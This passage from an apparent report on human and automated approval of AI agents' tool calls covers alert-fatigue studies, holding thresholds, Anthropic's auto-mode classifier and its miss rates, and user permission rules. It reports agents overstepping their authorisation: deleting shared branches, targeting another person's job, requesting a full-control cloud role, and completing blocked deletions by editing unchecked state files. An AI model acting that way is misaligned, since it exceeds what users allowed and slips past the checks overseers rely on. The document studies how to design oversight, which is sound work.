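The share of these alerts that were false depends on what counts as a true alert. If only alerts for successful attacks count, more than 99.9% were false. If alerts for failed attacks also count, at least 27% were true. If every alert that correctly describes what happened counts, at least 76% were true. The 1,114 alerts for successful attacks came from only three attacks, one of which caused 1,101 of them.

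Of the alerts with benign triggers, 2.7 million came from security tests that the centre had arranged with outside companies, and 2.6 million reported failures in its own logging. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's staff had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. Yang and colleagues needed help from two of the centre's analysts and extensive manual checking to identify the benign triggers, and the causes of almost a quarter of the alerts remained unknown.

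The tool raised many alerts but still missed four of the 11 successful attacks that the centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. Account owners, administrators or other tools found those four. A gate that stops many harmless calls may likewise still miss harmful ones.

The proportions may differ elsewhere. The research network accepts connections from all over the world, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from normal use. The data also cover only one of the centre's tools. A company with a closed network might see fewer failed attacks from outside.

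### Analysts facing 50% and 86% false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) directly tests how false alarms affect people's judgement. The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in 2019, partly from computer security courses, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. Such logins could be harmless, for instance if the user's location was disguised by a private network connection. The volunteers had a guide with typical travel times and advice, and chose whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst.

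The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. Each group judged 50 alerts, plus two attention checks. One group saw 25 real threats and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 real threats and 43 false alarms (86%). Nobody told the volunteers how many alerts were false or whether their answers were right.

The experiment's "false alarm rate" is the share of alerts that are false, or one minus the tool's precision. Axelsson uses the same phrase for the share of harmless events that set off an alert. The example company's 5% gate has a false alarm rate of 5% in Axelsson's sense but 98% in the experiment's sense. Even the 0.4% gate has a rate of 83% in the latter sense, close to the rate in the worse of the experiment's two conditions.

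| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real threats escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were real threats | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole set | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The result for detection, which corresponds to the catch rate, is inconclusive. The medians were nearly equal, and the difference between the averages, 78% in the 50% group and 69% in the 86% group, was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 25 people, and each person in the 86% group saw only seven real threats, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline of several percentage points. A decline from 78% to 69% would be more than enough to reverse the choice between the example company's two gates.

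The paper describes the fall in precision from 80% to 33% as "47%", but it is 47 percentage points, or a relative fall of 59%. Most of the fall is explained by the higher share of false alarms in the 86% group. Someone who correctly judged three quarters of real alerts and three quarters of false alarms would have a precision of 75% in the 50% group and 33% in the 86% group. The two groups did judge similar shares of all alerts correctly, 75% and 76% on average. The result shows that senior analysts would receive more needless escalations, but it is weak evidence that false alarms made the volunteers' judgement worse.

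The 86% group took 40% longer, although both groups judged the same number of alerts. The researchers suggest that these volunteers saw too few real threats to learn what one looks like, or that they spent more effort on checking. Despite the extra time, the two groups gave similar ratings for effort and frustration.

The task took about 15 to 20 minutes, so the experiment could not show what happens after months of false alarms. False alarms were fairly common for a laboratory experiment but rare compared with a real centre. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, and suggests that detection may suffer only when real threats are very rare. It also cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues that trained people on alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real threats. When both groups then judged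 the same new set, the group trained with more threats caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

Studies of other alarm systems that the paper reviews suggest that people who cannot check whether an alarm is correct tend to obey all alarms or ignore them all. The volunteers could check every alert against the guide, which may have protected their detection rate. A reviewer who sees only an unfamiliar command has less information to check it against.

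### Why the survey figures cannot be pooled

Vendors and trade bodies publish many figures on alert volume and false positives, and the figures vary widely. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) summarises a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by a seller of AI security software. The average organisation surveyed receives 4,330 alerts a day and has seven staff responsible for them, who investigate 37%. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, gives a median of about 100 alerts a day and a mean of nearly 1,000. A few very large organisations raise the mean, so an "average" organisation may resemble very few real ones.

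Respondents to the two surveys also appear to mean different things by "investigation". In the Ponemon survey, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day, or roughly two minutes per alert for each person in an eight-hour shift. Prophet Security's respondents said a thorough investigation takes a median of 45 minutes and a mean of 75. At 45 minutes each, seven people would finish about 75 alerts a day. Either the Ponemon respondents count a quick look as an investigation, or software does most of the investigating.

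Some widely quoted numbers are calculated rather than observed. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper, states that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. The figure comes from dividing 750 hours of work into eight-hour shifts, and it assumes that a person must look at every alert.

A figure of 51% refers to alerts in one source and to people in another. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) repeats a figure of 17,000 alerts a week, of which more than 51% are false positives, and adds that some studies put the share at 60% to 80%. In a conference talk, Yang and colleagues cite a study of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt that their team was overwhelmed. It is unclear whether the two figures have a common origin, but readers could easily confuse them.

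Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, collected practitioners' reports about grouping alerts by risk. In one report, the "false positive rate" fell from 78% to 48%. This is almost certainly the share of alerts that were false, since a tool that flagged 48% of all harmless events would be useless. In another, the "true positive rate" rose from 7% to 33%. This probably means precision, although the term normally means recall.

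Averaging such numbers would be meaningless because they describe different populations and units and use different definitions. The surveys are better evidence of what practitioners complain about. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden. In June 2026, practitioners told SANS Institute that they receive too many unconnected alerts with too little context. AI tools have not yet solved these problems, and *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) found that 79% of centres use AI tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow.

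An academic survey by Ndichu and colleagues found a similar gap between tools and evidence. They reviewed 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank, connect or explain alerts, and only a small number had tested a system in a working centre. They describe a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues as the closest to their own, but it is organised around how people and software share the work and covers alert screening only briefly.

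Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. They cite interviews and practitioners' reports, not measurements, for the fall in accuracy. They also describe overloaded analysts skimming alerts for severity, relying too heavily on the tool's severity score, or writing blanket suppression rules to cope. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such rules accumulate and persist. The evidence that analysts receive too many alerts is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how quickly their judgement declines.

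### From investigating alerts to approving calls

The base-rate arithmetic applies unchanged to approval gates, as does the problem of correct alerts about legitimate work. The findings about people are harder to transfer, especially to a user who answers prompts in the middle of another task. An analyst's whole job is to look for threats. The volunteers in the false-alarm experiment also had no other task, which may be one reason they caught most real threats while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

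A security analyst usually investigates something that has already happened. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) follow standard practice in collecting log entries from 25 minutes before an alert to 5 minutes after it. The reviewer of a held call can look at what came before it, but the call hasn't run yet, so the reviewer has to predict its effects. The reviewer can also prevent those effects by rejecting the call.

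Delay also does different harm in monitoring than in an approval queue. In November 2021, an intruder took over a server at the Illinois centre. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst blocked the server at 7:11. In the meantime, the intruder used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. If a gate had held the intruder's first command for approval, the command would have waited until morning and done no damage, but every legitimate command in the same queue would have waited too.

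The example company can review most held calls only briefly. At 21 seconds per call, roughly the pace of the 86% group in the experiment, reviewers would need three hours a day for the 509 calls that the 5% gate stops and 17 minutes for the 48 that the 0.4% gate stops. At 45 minutes per call, the median for a thorough security investigation, they would need about 380 hours a day for the 5% gate and 36 for the 0.4% gate. Even with the 0.4% gate, the company would need four or five full-time reviewers to investigate every held call that thoroughly, and agents would wait much longer for answers.

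Overload is also easier to see in a security centre than in an approval queue, because analysts who run out of time leave alerts unopened, and managers can count them. A held call blocks work until somebody answers or the request expires, so an overloaded reviewer has a reason to approve calls without reading them. The log then shows a decision for every call, even if the reviewer didn't read it.

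Analysts and reviewers also find different errors convenient. An analyst in doubt can pass an alert to a senior colleague or a customer. Alahmadi and colleagues heard that analysts at outsourced centres report many doubtful alerts to customers to be on the safe side. One volunteer in the experiment also described escalating extra alerts to avoid missing a threat. A reviewer who denies a doubtful call, however, stops somebody's work. Pressure that leads analysts to escalate too much may therefore lead reviewers to approve too much.

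Finally, an analyst often gets several chances to notice an attack, while a harmful tool call, such as the deletion of a customer database, may appear in the approval queue only once. The intrusion at the Illinois centre produced 1,101 alerts in less than four hours, and one would have been enough to start an investigation. If a person had a 13.6% chance of noticing each alert, independently of the others, ten alerts would give a 77% chance of noticing at least one.

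## Choosing which actions to hold

Every harmless call in an approval queue uses up attention that reviewers need to catch the harmful ones. Designers therefore have good reason to decide most calls without human review and to hold only those where a person's judgement is worth the attention it takes.

### Settling calls without a reviewer

Some calls need no review because they cannot do serious damage. In a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copies of files, an agent can delete everything it sees without touching the originals. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring and any tool that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For tools that have to reach live systems, narrow credentials can limit the damage. If the example company's invoice agent uses an account that can read invoices but not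 pay them, no gate has to check for payments. Somebody has to keep the credentials narrow, though. When a user at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

Other damage is easy to reverse. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues recommend that agents prefer drafts, dry runs (which report what a command would do without doing it), recycle bins and staged changes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents using software that rolls a command back if the approver blocks it. It also tests YoloFS, which blocks nothing but, after every command, gives the agent a summary of the changes and a way to revert them. Undo works only on systems the company controls, so it could not recall the customers' details from an auditor's inbox.

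Rules can settle many of the remaining calls. Allow rules suit operations that change nothing, such as searching text, but they have to be narrow. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Refuse rules suit operations that nobody should approve in the middle of a task. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, refuse recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Auto mode's classifier is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

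Whether the remaining calls are right depends on the circumstances. A second AI model can judge some of them, and a person can review the rest. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a gate in which a small model approved the routine 90% of calls and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. At the example company, the same proportion would queue 1,000 calls a day for review, nearly five times the 208 in the earlier example. To keep the queue shorter, the company has to decide more precisely which calls a person should review.

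### What makes a call worth holding

Chen and colleagues advise asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. They want designers to assign a procedure to payments, deletions, permission changes and outside messages, but not the same one for all of them. For low-risk navigation, a log entry and a later check may be enough.

Irreversible commands seem to be rare. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents. Only 1,148 calls (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands such as recursive deletes. At that rate the example company would have about 32 a day, which a reviewer could read carefully. But pattern matching finds only the forms its author thought of, so it would miss a script that deletes the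 same files in another way. It would also flag the deletion of a temporary folder, which is usually harmless.

Whether a call affects other people also matters, because such mistakes are harder to correct privately. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the health technology company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, but the exceptions they describe make its product less convenient, so there is little reason to doubt their accounts.

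An action that only reads data can still be worth holding if the data is sensitive. For example, a rule that allows all reads would let an agent open a bank statement without review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) classifies the type of action separately from the sensitivity of the data.

Whether an action fits the task depends on the conversation as well as the call. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A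 rule that checks only the command cannot separate these calls from legitimate ones.

Software also has to recognise these properties before it can act on them. Yan built a gate in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and input format and labels its likely consequences. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time, and its full set of labels agreed 69% of the time. In a simulation on 120 tools, rules meant to refuse a whole category missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share missed to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so results should be better on ordinary ones. But the model labels each tool once, not each call, so it cannot distinguish an email to a colleague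 from an email to a stranger.

### A threshold for holding

A designer can compare the three verdicts by their expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that a call is harmful, *c* the share of harmful calls that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of harmless calls that they wrongly deny. Let *L* be the loss if a harmful call runs, *D* the loss from blocking a harmless call, and *t* the loss from doing one review.

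| Verdict | Cost if the call is harmful | Cost if the call is harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | *L* | 0 |
| Hold | *t* + (1 − *c*) × *L* | *t* + *f* × *D* |
| Refuse | 0 | *D* |

Allowing a call therefore costs *p* × *L* on average. Holding it costs *t* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*. Holding is cheaper than allowing when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review and of wrong denials. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

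*p* > (*t* + *f* × *D*) ÷ (*c* × *L* + *f* × *D*)

Suppose a harmful call costs $20,000, a review costs $4, reviewers wrongly deny one harmless call in ten, and each wrong denial costs $10. If reviewers catch 75% of harmful calls, a call is worth holding when its probability of being harmful is above 5 ÷ 15,001, which is about 0.03%, or one in 3,000. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 2,721, which is about 0.18%, or one in 544. Reviewers who catch fewer harmful calls should therefore receive fewer calls, because each review prevents less harm.

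The criteria for holding an action affect *L* and *p* in the formula. *L* is lower if the action can be undone, and higher if it has outside reach or involves sensitive data. *p* is higher if the action fits the task poorly. The threshold depends heavily on the loss. If a harmful call cost only $200, the threshold at a 75% catch rate would rise from 0.03% to 3.3%.

The formula can give absurd advice because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of harmful calls however long the queue is. The example company's base rate of 0.1% is above the 0.03% threshold, so the formula implies that the company should hold all 10,000 calls a day, even if its gate cannot distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones. A small team would not still catch 75% of harmful calls in a queue that long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats oversight as the allocation of a limited resource among reviewers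 who tire, and argues that sending them too many actions can reduce safety. It also argues for limiting how many actions a gate sends to people, because an attacker could otherwise flood them with requests.

The formula for a single call leaves out the effect of a lower *c* on the other held calls. On the day in the earlier example, the company held 208 calls and reviewers denied 6 of the 8 harmful ones. Suppose the gate held another 100 calls, one of them harmful. Their 1% chance of harm is thirty times the threshold, but if the longer queue reduced the catch rate from 75% to 65%, reviewers would stop an average of 5.85 of the 9 harmful calls, fewer than the original 6. The extra holds increase the number of harmful calls stopped only if the catch rate stays above about 67%. A team can check this by lengthening the queue for a trial period and measuring the catch rate with seeded tests.

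Refusing the call outright may cost less than allowing or holding it. The next table gives the cheapest verdict at each level of risk, using the same loss, review cost and rate of wrong denials as before.

| Cost of blocking a harmless call | Catch rate | Allow | Hold | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 75% | below 0.03% | 0.03% to 0.1% | above 0.1% |
| $10 | 13.6% | below 0.05% | never | above 0.05% |
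| $1,000 | 75% | below 0.7% | 0.7% to 15% | above 15% |
| $1,000 | 13.6% | below 3.7% | 3.7% to 4.9% | above 4.9% |

If wrongly blocking an action would do little harm, for example because the agent can quickly find another route, holding it makes sense only in a narrow range of cases, and never when the reviewers are poor. Holding is most useful when blocking a legitimate action would do serious harm and the reviewers are good, such as when an experienced accountant reviews a large payment that is due today.

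Few organisations can estimate *p* to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the formula is more useful for comparing classes of calls, such as outside emails with attachments and edits to internal notes, than for judging single calls. *CURA* (2026) avoids estimating costs. Its monitor adds up warning signs as an agent works and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A statistical procedure sets this limit to keep false alarms within a chosen rate, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting for each harmful action caught.

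### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these choices. According to Anthropic's account of its design, the software handles a call in this order:

1. It applies the user's rules and a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything. Calls to those tools run immediately.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
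3. Other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier. Its first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags a call, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. A blocked call does not run. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block.

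When auto mode blocks a call, it at first refuses it rather than holding it for a person to review. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks, or stops if it is running from a script with nobody to ask.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions, and a separate program scans those results before the agent reads them. Without this information, the classifier may be unable to trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The classifier still did worse when Anthropic included the explanations and results.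 When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless calls by Anthropic employees, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and still flags about 89% of the overeager actions the first stage caught. If the example company instead sent everything the first stage flags to a person, reviewers would see more than 850 calls a day and would need to catch about 89% of the overeager actions among them to match the second stage.

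The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

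In August 2026, Anthropic reported the 89% catch rate in the tester study and a pilot in which the safety firm Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with attacks it had not. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic did not give a new false-positive rate, and the earlier 0.4% may no longer hold because a stricter classifier may block more harmless calls.

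In another August result, none of 720 prompt injection attempts by the testing firm Trajectory Labs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own and left few for the classifier to block. Willison wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code.

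Gusto's own analysis found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, and the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about 60 calls. To show that the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to check how many of them stopped something harmful.

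How Anthropic configures the gate now affects most of its users. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

### Vague requests and unchecked routes

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were clear about the goal but vague about which items to change, how far the change could spread or how risky it was. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 such prompts about running and maintaining software. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the gate's decision on each with a reference answer.

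The system let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which bypassed the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These rates do not contradict Anthropic's, because the prompts were designed to be hard and ordinary work contains fewer such cases. Reasonable people might also disagree with the reference answers, since the requests left the limits of the task open. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Still, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it saw and a slightly larger share of the harmless ones, so on these requests it did no better than chance at telling them apart. When a request is vague, asking the user what they meant would probably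 help more than trying to guess better.

When the expected command was unavailable for a clean-up task, agents achieved much the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state, and these edits were not checked. The system missed 92.9% of the harmful actions in those tasks. *Shall We Approve?*, which tested a later version of Claude Code, notes that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier. A gate that holds deletion commands therefore also needs to cover other ways to make the same deletion, because an agent may use one without intending to evade the gate.

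### Rules that users write for themselves

A user who knows in advance what an agent may do could write rules and avoid most prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of email, travel and other errands. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

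One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
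| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between the actions, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. They also blocked less than model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

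Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to the moment of action, when they usually approved. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants also went against their own earlier answers. Of the overreach actions they had said beforehand they would never allow, 56 later reached them as prompts, and they approved 24.

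Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so it is unclear why those who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, much as Li and colleagues found that security alerts raised some people's trust in a compromised agent.

Yan assigned only the first participants at random. Later recruits all went to the rules group, which grew from 16 to 35. In the original random sample, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the extra recruitment does not explain the result. That estimate is rough because the rules group had only 16 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

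In the model-screened group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so every one that ran had a person's approval. Participants in this group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked no more overreach. This is weak evidence that a shorter queue doesn't improve decisions, because the study took about 11 minutes and even 18 prompts may not have tired anyone.

Participants blocked overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. They read plain descriptions rather than shell commands, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had frequent reminders to check for it. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. In each group, 84% to 100% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The actions had no real consequences. The four categories were also so broad that a firm rule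 on spending would have either blocked the necessary airport ride or allowed the lounge pass.

Yan concludes that "ask" postpones a decision and should not look like a cautious middle setting. Before users choose an "ask" rule, software could show them how often it would interrupt them. After repeated approvals, it could suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and apply it only if the user confirms it. For reversible actions, it could start a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels.

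### When to ask during a task

Small errors accumulate over a long, ordinary task, so a threshold for single calls does not determine how often to check the work. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task has only about a 35% chance. Zhou, Roy and colleagues looked for the checkpoints that minimise the time needed to finish such a task correctly (*When Should Users Check?*, 2026).

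They first watched eight people use existing agents. People usually confirmed whether the final result looked right and, if it did not, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the time for these activities. If the user has verified step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

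*T*(*i*, *j*) = time to confirm + P(no error by *j*) × *T\**(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [time to find, correct and redo + *T\**(*m* − 1)]

Here *T\**(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish after the user has verified step *k*, and the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best checkpoints. In one example with five steps, the first two each have a 70% chance of success and the others 85% or 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, they should check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The schedule skips the check after step 4, where the agent is fairly reliable and little work would need redoing.

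Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried scheduled checks and a single check at the end, with errors planted at the same place in both. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

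The experiment probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven trials had a planted error, but by the researchers' estimates of agent accuracy, about a third of such tasks would have no error. Extra checks only add time to error-free tasks, so more reliable agents would reduce the benefit further.

The model also accounts only for time. Replacing a wrong item in a shopping cart takes a few seconds, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. A team could use the holding threshold for those actions and a time-based schedule for everything else.

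*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing work and attention between a person and an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not help people correct such actions equally well once these were visible. Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. These findings support reviewing a plan before work starts, but they also suggest that approving the plan cannot replace holding a dangerous step within it.

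### Automated review, firm limits or human decisions

Anthropic argues for replacing most approvals with automated review, except for high-stakes infrastructure, because people performed poorly in its tests and approvals interrupt work. It reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. But an attacker who finds one request that the classifier accepts can try it on every customer, whereas an attack that fools one tired reviewer may fail with the next.

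Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. These limits have the great advantage of working even if no human or model recognises the attack. However, an agent needs some authority to be useful. Barring an email agent from contacting outsiders makes it safe but also stops it from sending anything to the auditors.

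Limits are often combined with accountability, meaning that a named person answers for what an agent does. The Gusto engineer who checks production changes by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Responsibility gives people a reason to set sensible limits, but it does not undo damage, and it depends on an accurate record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' closing reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the agents' actions, so whoever is accountable needs the log as well as the report. The Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, objects to treating oversight as the individual user's burden. People can intervene usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it does and have enough control to stop it in time; otherwise, accountability mainly determines who takes the blame.

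Others want people to keep making the decisions, but under better conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes stopping agents before consequential steps and letting the person choose between alternatives, whereas most prompts offer one action to accept or reject. It also proposes letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. The best argument for this position is that users know what they meant, which is what Anthropic's classifier most often misjudged. Yan's results weaken this argument, because people who knew the task still approved many actions outside it. Reviewing changes in batches is also suitable only when the changes can wait or be reversed.

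The right choice depends on the type of call. For the example company's software agents, a sandbox and automated refusals should handle most code changes, because after a wrong refusal the agent only has to make one more attempt. The email to the auditors is worth holding because the company cannot recall it and it would send customers' data outside, when the employee asked only for sales figures. Refusing it outright would also do harm, because the auditors need those figures. Holding the email only helps, however, if the reviewer has the time and information to notice the second sheet.

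## Running the approval queue

The time a reviewer has for each held call depends on how many calls arrive and how many people share them. In the base-rate example, the company's 5% gate stops about 509 calls a day. Suppose it holds them all for review, they arrive over ten hours, and each takes five minutes to review. That is 42.4 hours of work, or enough for 4.2 people working all ten hours. Four reviewers would fall behind by about three calls an hour. Five could keep up, but calls would still wait because they arrive at uneven intervals.

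### How many reviewers the queue needs

Call centres estimate such waits with the Erlang C formula, and *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, applies it to the calls that agents refer to people. Let *λ* be the number of calls that arrive in an hour, *μ* the number one reviewer can finish in an hour, and *c* the number of reviewers. The load is *a* = *λ* ÷ *μ*. The chance that a new call has to wait is

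*P* = *X* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

and the mean wait is *P* ÷ (*cμ* − *λ*). For the 5% gate, *λ* is 50.9, *μ* is 12 and *a* is 4.24. With five reviewers *P* is 0.65, so the mean wait is 0.65 ÷ 9.1 hours, or 4.3 minutes. The table also covers the 48 calls a day that the 0.4% gate stops.

| Held calls a day | Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Calls that wait | Mean wait |
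| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 509 | 5 | 85% | 65% | 4.3 minutes |
| 509 | 6 | 71% | 35% | 1.0 minute |
| 509 | 7 | 61% | 17% | 0.3 minutes |
| 48 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 3.3 minutes |
| 48 | 2 | 20% | 7% | 0.2 minutes |

A small queue needs proportionally more spare reviewer time. The single reviewer in the fourth row is free for 60% of the day, yet calls wait almost as long as they do with five busy reviewers. This is because nobody else can take a call that arrives during a review.

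The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), that reviewers are interchangeable, and that every call stays in the queue until it is reviewed. It also assumes that the queue has run long enough to settle. Agents can easily break the first assumption. If a scheduled job sends a fifth of the day's calls in one hour, that hour needs more than eight reviewers, so a company should staff the queue for its busiest hour.

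Uneven review times matter as well. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for a single server, which here means one reviewer:

mean wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × mean review time

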